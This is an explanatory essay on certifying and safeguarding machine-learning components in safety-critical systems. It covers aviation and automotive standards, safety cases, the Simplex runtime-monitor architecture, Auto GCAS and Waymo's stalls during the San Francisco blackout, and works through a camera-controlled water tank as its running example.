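A decision with ten conditions may need as few as 11 MC/DC tests, compared with 1,024 to cover every combination. But MC/DC can miss a bug such as the wrong number format in the faulty tank program. DO-178C also requires tests with extreme values. A reading of 4,095 would expose the fault, because the program would store it as −1 and open the valve. Much of the standard's strength comes from requiring different kinds of checks, so that one can catch what another misses.

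Under DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, developers may replace some reviews and tests with proofs. They must use a sound method and justify every assumption. To drop the coverage measurement too, they must show in another way that the requirements are complete and that all the code has a purpose. They still have to test the program on the real computer, because a proof about the source code does not cover the compiler or the hardware. Airbus used proofs instead of some tests of individual functions in the A380's software before DO-333 existed.

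### Tracing a requirement to a weight

DO-178C assumes that people write the requirements and programmers turn them into code. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes what goes wrong when a network learns its behaviour from data. The three work for the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus and Collins. The table applies the paper's main points to the tank.

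| Step | Four-line program | Camera network |
|---|---|---|
| State the requirement | One sentence covers all 4,096 readings | Example pictures stand in for a definition |
| Trace it to the implementation | Two lines of code | Millions of weights, none of which means "ignore the fog" |
| Measure coverage | Missed code shows which tests are lacking | One picture can exercise the entire network |
| Look for unwanted behaviour | Code without a requirement stands out | No weight stands out |
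| Move it to the final computer | A compiler translates the code | A network trained on one kind of machine runs on another, with different arithmetic |

The loss of traceability matters most, because several other checks depend on it. A reviewer can expect an explanation of why a line of code exists, but the only explanation for why a weight is 0.31 instead of 0.29 is that training produced that value.

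Engineers can still trace which pictures they collected, who labelled them, which version of the training program they used and which network it produced. They can also require the training data to cover a list of conditions, such as ten levels of fog and five liquids. The National Academies recommend that a separate team collect its own data for verification, so that both teams are less likely to overlook the same conditions. But they concede that developers cannot check before deployment whether the data vary in every way that will matter. The training data may therefore include no pictures of foam, even when engineers have a complete record of how the network was produced.

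Much of the old process still works. Engineers can analyse what happens if the network underestimates a level, control which version they install, and apply DO-178C to the conventional code that runs the network.

### What aviation regulators propose

Existing rules leave a gap. UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* finds the current certification specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for some aspects of machine learning. EASA is writing new rules for the whole of European aviation. EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels of AI by the role that humans keep:

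- Level 0 collects and analyses information without a link to decisions.
- Level 1 assists people.
- Level 2 acts automatically under human oversight.
- Level 3 may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

These levels describe how much authority a system has. EASA also considers the system's effect on safety, because even a Level 1 system could mislead a pilot into a crash.

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and networks trained by supervised or unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace. The comment period closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had yet to publish its responses (AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends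 to Level 3 and reinforcement learning, with comments due by 12 August.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept no learned component at Level A or B of the software scale, and only networks trained by supervised learning before installation. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. Developers may retrain a network on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses in aviation if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. This stricter position would exclude many neural networks at any software level.

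A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a document, named both ED-324 and ARP6983, that may come to play the role of DO-178C for learned components. The draft covers supervised networks that do not change in operation, up to Level C (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). An early ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

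The draft adds a separate development process for the learned component. Engineers define what the component must do, prepare the data, train the network and verify it, then show that it still performs as required once installed on the aircraft's computer. The FAA is concerned that this emphasizes the process too much and the installed network too little. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency wants measurements of the installed network, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the permitted inputs.

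The FAA has a good argument, because a careful team can still train a bad network. But its measurements depend on test data, so a regulator also needs evidence about the development process, which is the only way to check where the data came from and whether the developers had already trained on them.

The FAA has also worked through one small application, a neural network designed by Collins that recommends a cruising altitude and replaces an algorithm that requires heavy computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function belongs to Level D. Collins documented the network's design, operating domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy existing rules. The example is useful, but it is an easy case because engineers can check the network against the algorithm it replaces. No such reference exists for a network that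 detects obstacles in camera images.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on three years of research, finds that it is still uncertain how to certify such applications with confidence.

### Cars, factories and process plants

Carmakers have long used ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. But a car can be dangerous even when every part works as designed, as Uber's path prediction did in Tempe. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse and situations beyond the system's abilities.

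ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles, with guidance on data, training and how to argue that a network is safe enough. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before experts have agreed on a full standard.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but leaves the choice of design methods largely to the developer. It contains long lists of hazards and questions that the safety case must address, so a company cannot leave out unusual situations such as pedestrians in carnival costumes. The third edition (2023) added autonomous trucks. The standard is voluntary for carmakers in the United States.

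Standards for factories and plants are further behind. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI mainly as a way to correct faults, and advises against that use at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, sets no requirements but sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that developers can assess with existing safety standards, technology that requires additional measures, and technology for which no known measures are sufficient. ISO/IEC 24029 describes how to assess a neural network's robustness, including by formal methods.

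None of these documents fills the gap in IEC 61511, the main safety standard for the process industry. Fink and colleagues noted in 2025 that it does not cover neural networks in the systems that bring a plant to a safe state. The tank's owner would therefore have no recognised way under the standard to justify relying on the camera network as the only protection against an overflow. Aramco's gas plant avoids the problem because its learning agents work alongside conventional interlocks.

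### When the EU's high-risk duties begin

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks, control data quality, keep records and enable human oversight. EU lawmakers have postponed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use. These include AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas or electricity.
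- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already need safety approval under certain EU laws, such as lifts.

A camera that protects a public water tank would probably fall under the earlier date. Aircraft and cars follow their own laws, and the EU has to add the Act's requirements to those laws. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 for this purpose. *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (THEMIS 5.0, 2026) covers the changes that have applied since 2 December 2026. These changes include bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and are separate from the high-risk duties.

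### A safety case for the camera

Many of these standards ask for a safety case. A short one for the tank might look like this:

- Claim: the tank overflows less than once in 500 years.
- Argument: the tank can overflow only if two things go wrong during the same filling. The network has to miss the limit, and a separate float switch, which closes a second valve, has to fail.
- Evidence: the network recognised the limit in all of 3,000 test fillings, and the float switch worked in all of 300 tests. The tank fills 200 times a year.

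By the rule of three, each test gives 95 percent confidence in its bound: the network misses the limit in fewer than one filling in 1,000, and the switch fails in fewer than one in 100. The network therefore misses the limit at most 0.2 times a year. If the switch catches all but one in 100 of these errors, the tank overflows at most 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years. The confidence that both bounds hold is at least 90 percent. A real safety case would also need evidence about the valves, the power supply and the four-line program.

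This safety case would fail if the engineers had tested with clean water but the production liquid foamed in one out of every 2,000 fillings. The foam would hide the waterline from the camera and jam the float, so both protections would fail together and the tank would overflow once every ten years.

Each limit is correct on its own, since one failure in 2,000 is rarer than both one in 1,000 and one in 100. The mistake is to multiply them, which is valid only if the network and the switch fail independently. Because the safety case sets out the argument, a reviewer who knows about foam can find the mistake without understanding the network.

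### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably reached a hot air duct.

The Nimrod had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared for the Ministry of Defence a few years before the accident. Haddon-Cave found that it contained many errors and left many hazards open or unclassified. The people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident.

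In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a good hazard analysis.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short, easy to understand and written by the people responsible for the system. He suggested calling them "risk cases". Defenders of safety cases can also point out that developers who don't write one still have reasons for thinking their system is safe, and the same bias affects those reasons. A written safety case at least lets reviewers check them.

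This is a good defence of writing arguments down, but it does not answer Leveson's point about who writes them and why. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby address that point with Assurance 2.0, a method they introduced in 2020. It requires authors and reviewers to search for defeaters, which are doubts that would overturn the argument, and to record how they answered each one. They should accept the case only when no remaining doubt could credibly change the conclusion.

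Assurance 2.0 also calls for judging how well a piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. The tests with clean water would have gone equally well whether or not foam was a problem, so they provide no evidence about foam. With the production liquid, a tank that foams in one filling out of 2,000 would have a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 fillings without foam. A foam-free result would therefore be about 4.5 times as likely with a tank that never foams.

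Such calculations help engineers choose tests, but they shouldn't read a single score for the whole case as its probability of being right. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA showed that a dozen earlier methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments could produce implausible results. Assurance 2.0 also can't account for a problem nobody has thought of, so if no one on the team knows about foam, the case will pass. This limitation is most serious for learned components, because nobody can list their possible errors.

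### Do standards reduce accidents?

Airliners became very safe while their software makers followed DO-178C and its predecessors. This is only weak evidence that the standards work, because engines, pilot training and air traffic control improved during the same decades. Almost all airliner software also follows the same standard, so researchers have no comparable airliners without it.

In 2003 Andy German of the British defence company QinetiQ reported on an analysis of software for the C-130J military transport aircraft. The analysts found errors even though the software had already passed certification, and they saw no significant difference between Level A and Level B software. Level B does not require MC/DC, so this suggests that the extra work at Level A may gain little. But the finding comes from one aircraft, concerns faults rather than accidents, and does not show what would happen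 if developers dropped the standard altogether.

A standard that checks code against requirements also cannot correct a wrong assumption in the hazard assessment. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading, as its specification required. Boeing had assumed in its hazard assessment that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract such a movement. The crashes are stronger evidence about how well Boeing and the FAA carried out that assessment than about DO-178C.

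The evidence that safety cases work is just as thin. Leveson complained in 2011 that there were few careful evaluations of them. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed the literature and interviewed practitioners for a 2017 NASA report, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*. They found support for several benefits, such as clearer reasoning about risks, but this support came mostly from experience and expert opinion rather than comparisons of accident rates.

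Such a comparison would be difficult even if companies cooperated. Suppose 1,000 plants follow one standard and each have a serious accident once every 1,000 years on average, while 1,000 similar plants follow another standard that halves the rate. Over ten years, the expected number of accidents is ten in the first group and five in the second. If the two standards were equally good, 15 accidents would still split at least that unevenly about 30 percent of the time. Researchers would need several decades of records to detect a real halving reliably, and by then both standards would have changed. Faults and near misses are more frequent, so studying them could give an answer sooner if companies report them in the same way. No such records exist for ED-324, which EUROCAE has not yet published.

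## Designs that limit what a learned component can do

Nobody can prove that the camera network in the tank wall always reads the level correctly, but engineers can build the plant so that a wrong reading does not cause an overflow. They add a much simpler part, which they can verify, to override the network when the level gets too high.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier. It has three parts:

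- An advanced controller runs the plant in normal operation. It may be a neural network, and nobody has to verify it.
- A baseline controller can keep the plant safe. It is simple enough to verify.
- A runtime monitor, which engineers also verify, determines which controller's commands reach the plant.

The monitor repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. It measures the state of the plant and receives the advanced controller's next command.
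2. It calculates where that command could take the plant before the next check.
3. If the baseline controller could still keep the plant safe from there, the monitor passes the command on.
4. Otherwise, it switches to the baseline controller.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the baseline controller does not have to do the advanced controller's job. A baseline controller that can only brake can keep a car from hitting a wall, even though it can never get the car to its destination.

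The monitor must switch to the baseline controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. A state is recoverable only if the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), engineers commonly make the monitor switch a little before the system reaches the edge of the recoverable states. They calculate this margin from how fast the system can change and how long the monitor waits between checks.

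### Where the float switch has to trip

Suppose the tank holds 2,500 litres, one for each millimetre of height, and liquid flows in at up to 2 litres a second. The camera network controls the inlet valve. A float switch, which uses no software, closes a second valve in the same pipe. The float switch is the monitor, and the baseline controller's only action is to close the second valve.

The second valve takes 5 seconds to close. If liquid enters at the full rate until the valve is shut, another 10 litres flow in after the switch trips. The switch therefore has to trip at least 10 litres below the brim, with an extra allowance for the float's error. In general, the margin has to be at least

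*m* = *q* · (*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>close</sub>) + *e*

Here *q* is the highest possible inflow, *t*<sub>notice</sub> is the time the monitor takes to detect the level, *t*<sub>close</sub> is the time the valve takes to close, and *e* is the largest sensor error, converted to litres. A float that reacts instantly but may read 15 millimetres too low needs a margin of 25 litres, so it has to trip at 2,475 millimetres or below. A computer that checks the level ten times a second would add 0.2 litres to that margin, and an operator who takes a minute to notice an alarm and press a button would add 120 litres.

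The network is supposed to close its own valve at 2,000 millimetres, so the float switch acts only if something has gone badly wrong.

### What engineers still have to prove

The argument that the tank cannot overflow is now a short calculation, but it relies on several facts about the plant:

- No more than 2 litres a second can enter, whatever the network commands.
- The second valve closes within 5 seconds, even after years without moving.
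- The float never reads more than 15 millimetres too low.
- The network cannot hold the second valve open.
- The float switch always works, including during a power cut.

If somebody installs a pump that delivers 3 litres a second, 15 litres enter while the valve closes. With the float reading 15 millimetres too low, the tank overflows by 5 litres. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails whenever the real system differs significantly from the model behind the calculation.

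*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that Simplex keeps a plant safe only if the monitor and the baseline controller run in every cycle, so a crash of the operating system they run on can remove the protection. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that runs the monitor and controller on a separate chip. For the tank, a spring that closes the second valve when the power fails would serve a similar purpose.

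Engineers can rule out an overflow without proving anything about the network, because the calculation holds for any command the network might give. They don't need to define which pictures show a full tank or model how the network's chip rounds numbers. They can also retrain the network every week without repeating the calculation, whereas retraining normally makes earlier test results much less useful.

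But the calculation covers only overflows. A network that never opened the valve would meet the safety requirement and leave the tank empty. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend monitors as additional protection, not to justify installing a controller that nobody has confidence in.

Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the advanced controller. If the second valve reopens as soon as the level falls, a faulty network may repeatedly fill the tank to the trip level until that valve wears out. A latched monitor leaves the baseline controller in charge until a set condition is met, such as an operator inspecting the network.

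### Fighter aircraft that pull up automatically

The clearest evidence from operational use comes from the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed it together (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). The unverified controller here is the pilot. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

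In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when Auto GCAS took over and levelled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force began installing the system in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air Force Magazine. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Neither count is dated, so they may cover different periods.

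These rescues are strong evidence that the system works, because an unconscious pilot cannot pull up. The laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths caused by flying into the ground, which make up three quarters of all F-16 deaths. The 98 percent figure is harder to judge, because a list of rescues does not include the crashes the system failed to prevent.

Auto GCAS also has an easier task than most monitors. Mountains do not move, so it does not need a neural network to recognise them, and the same manoeuvre works in most emergencies.

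*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a less abrupt monitor on a modified F-16 in September 2024. The monitor blends the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and gives the backup more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit. In 14 tests on five flights, the monitor had to enforce limits on altitude, position and g-force, sometimes while the pilot tried to break them. In one test, it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both limits.

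The researchers count all 14 tests as successes, although the g-force slightly exceeded its limit of 4. Limiting the command prevented this in their mathematical model, but the real aircraft responded differently. The excess was harmless, but it shows why limits need a margin. Even with 14 successes in 14 tests, the true failure rate could be as high as 19 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

### Trials with learned controllers

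A person was flying in all these cases. The evidence for monitors that supervise learned controllers is thinner.

*Aero-VPA* (2026) reports on a learned drone controller that completed one mission in 7 of 36 attempts without a safety shield. The shield more than doubled the success rate on that mission, with 20 successes in one series of attempts and 19 in another. Across all five missions, the shielded controller completed 94 of 180 attempts, so it still failed almost half the time.

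In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) leave even the baseline controller unverified and rely on checks during operation instead. In one of their case studies, neural networks control groups of F-16s and occasionally give unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevent collisions. The proof that they do so still depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

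A vehicle can also avoid collisions and still fail its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes tests in which researchers inserted random faults into a vehicle's high-level commands. A monitor that protected only the vehicle did not keep it on its mission. The researchers reached the same conclusion in a small trial where a trained network gave the commands.

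### Limiting where a system operates

Engineers can also keep a learned component away from conditions it handles badly. The National Academies give the example of a car whose self-driving mode works only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather.

Some of these limits are easy to enforce. A conventional program can check a map and a clock, so Waymo can reliably keep its cars off California's freeways. Fog is harder to detect. If the car uses a learned component to recognise fog, that component will sometimes miss it, and the car will drive in conditions it was supposed to avoid.

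Waymo's first flood restrictions avoided this problem by using weather limits and changes to the cars' maps, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). The restrictions did not depend on the car judging the water's depth, but they required someone to predict which roads would flood.

Developers can train a separate detector to warn of unfamiliar inputs. The detector compares each new input with the features the network learned in training, but a network learns only the features it needs for its task. If the colour of the liquid never varied in the training pictures, the network may not represent colour, and the detector may miss an unfamiliar liquid. Developers can test the detector on unusual pictures kept out of its training, but the National Academies warn that these may not resemble the surprises that occur in use.

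### Releasing changes in stages

A staged release limits how many machines a faulty update can reach. Suppose a company fills each of its 1,000 tanks 200 times a year, and a new version of the camera network fails in one filling out of 20. If the company installs that version on every tank at once, it can expect about 830 failures in the first month. If it starts with ten tanks, it can expect about eight, which is enough to notice the problem and return to the old version.

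Ten tanks are filled about 167 times in a month, which is usually too few fillings to reveal a rare fault. By the rule of three, a month without a failure shows only that the new version fails in fewer than one filling out of 56, so the company has to keep watching for failures as it expands the release.

Data files need the same treatment as software, as Cloudflare learned when a faulty file reached its whole network within seconds. Restoring an earlier neural network is technically easy because its weights are also a file. But the old network may no longer suit the plant if the liquid or the lighting has changed, and restoring it does not undo an overflow that has already happened.

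### Guidance for industrial and nuclear plants

CISA and its partner agencies recommend many of these precautions for industrial control. They say operators should be able to return every process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control, and should set thresholds for doing so, such as a minimum level of AI performance. They also recommend testing new systems on separate equipment, including real hardware, before using them in the working plant.

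The agencies also advise plants to limit AI that controls equipment without a person in between, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where possible, plants should send data out to the AI system rather than give it permanent access to the control network.

Manual control is a weaker fallback than it seems. The guidance warns that operators may lose the skills they need to run equipment without AI. Operators also need time to react, so an alarm has to sound much earlier than an automatic switch would trip.

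In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada published joint, non-binding principles for AI in nuclear plants. Under these principles, the care that developers should take depends on how independently the AI acts and how serious a failure would be. British guidelines already limit how reliable anyone may assume safety-critical software to be. A reactor that needs a lower failure rate than this limit allows therefore cannot rely on a single program, whether or not the program uses AI.

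### Shared errors and false alarms

A monitor cannot correct an error that it shares with the component it supervises. If the tank's monitor relied on the camera network instead of a float, it would not intervene when the level was 2,490 millimetres but the network estimated 1,700. A second camera network would share many of the first one's errors, so a float is the better sensor for the monitor.

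Cars can use separate sensors too. Lidar can detect that something solid is ahead without identifying it. A monitor that braked for any solid object in the car's path would not have depended on the changing labels in Uber's software. But lidar cannot show that a row of cones closes a lane if the gaps between them are wide enough to drive through. The monitor would need its own learned component to recognise the closure, and nobody can write a full specification for that component either.

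Operators will probably disconnect a monitor that raises too many false alarms. Suppose that a detector checks ten camera pictures a second for fog and closes the valve when it finds any. If it is wrong about one clear picture in 100,000, it will close the valve almost nine times a day. Requiring five alarms in a row would prevent most isolated false alarms, but not those from a reflection that lasts for minutes. It would also take half a second, and so need one more litre of margin.

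Pilots might also switch off a system that kept taking control for no reason. One design rule for Auto GCAS, according to Air Combat Command, is therefore that it should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground.

### When stopping is dangerous

Simplex needs a safe state for the baseline controller to reach. A tank may be safe with its valve closed, but not if it supplies cooling water to a furnace. An airliner cannot stop in the air, though it can circle. A reactor continues to produce heat after it shuts down, so its cooling has to keep working. A car can usually stop, but it may block the road for other people.

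On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, and they drove through more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog developed, and cars stood in traffic waiting for a response.

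*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. The 829 Waymo cars in the area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96 percent of cases, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to retrieve it. One stalled car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency concedes that it cannot use its records to fully separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut.

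Asking a remote operator for help is a sensible precaution for one uncertain car on a quiet street, but it works much less well when hundreds of cars are uncertain for the same reason. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Suppose all 70 were helping the 829 cars in San Francisco, and each request took one minute. If every car asked once an hour, 14 operators would be enough. If every car asked after every three minutes of driving, each would get an answer about once every 12 minutes and stand still for about nine of those minutes.

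Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". That is reasonable, but a safety case for the cars would still have to cover such an event. The cars' fallback assumed that somebody would answer promptly, which did not happen for many cars at once. It also required a working connection, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut disrupted mobile networks too. Stanford CIS adds that some stopped robotaxis blocked others, so staff may have to move cars in a particular order to clear a street.

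Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a regional power cut, so that cars can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without requesting help, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should prevent the same kind of backlog, but it also removes a human check during an emergency. Police officers may be directing traffic by hand at such times, a situation that led to one of Waymo's recalls in November 2026.
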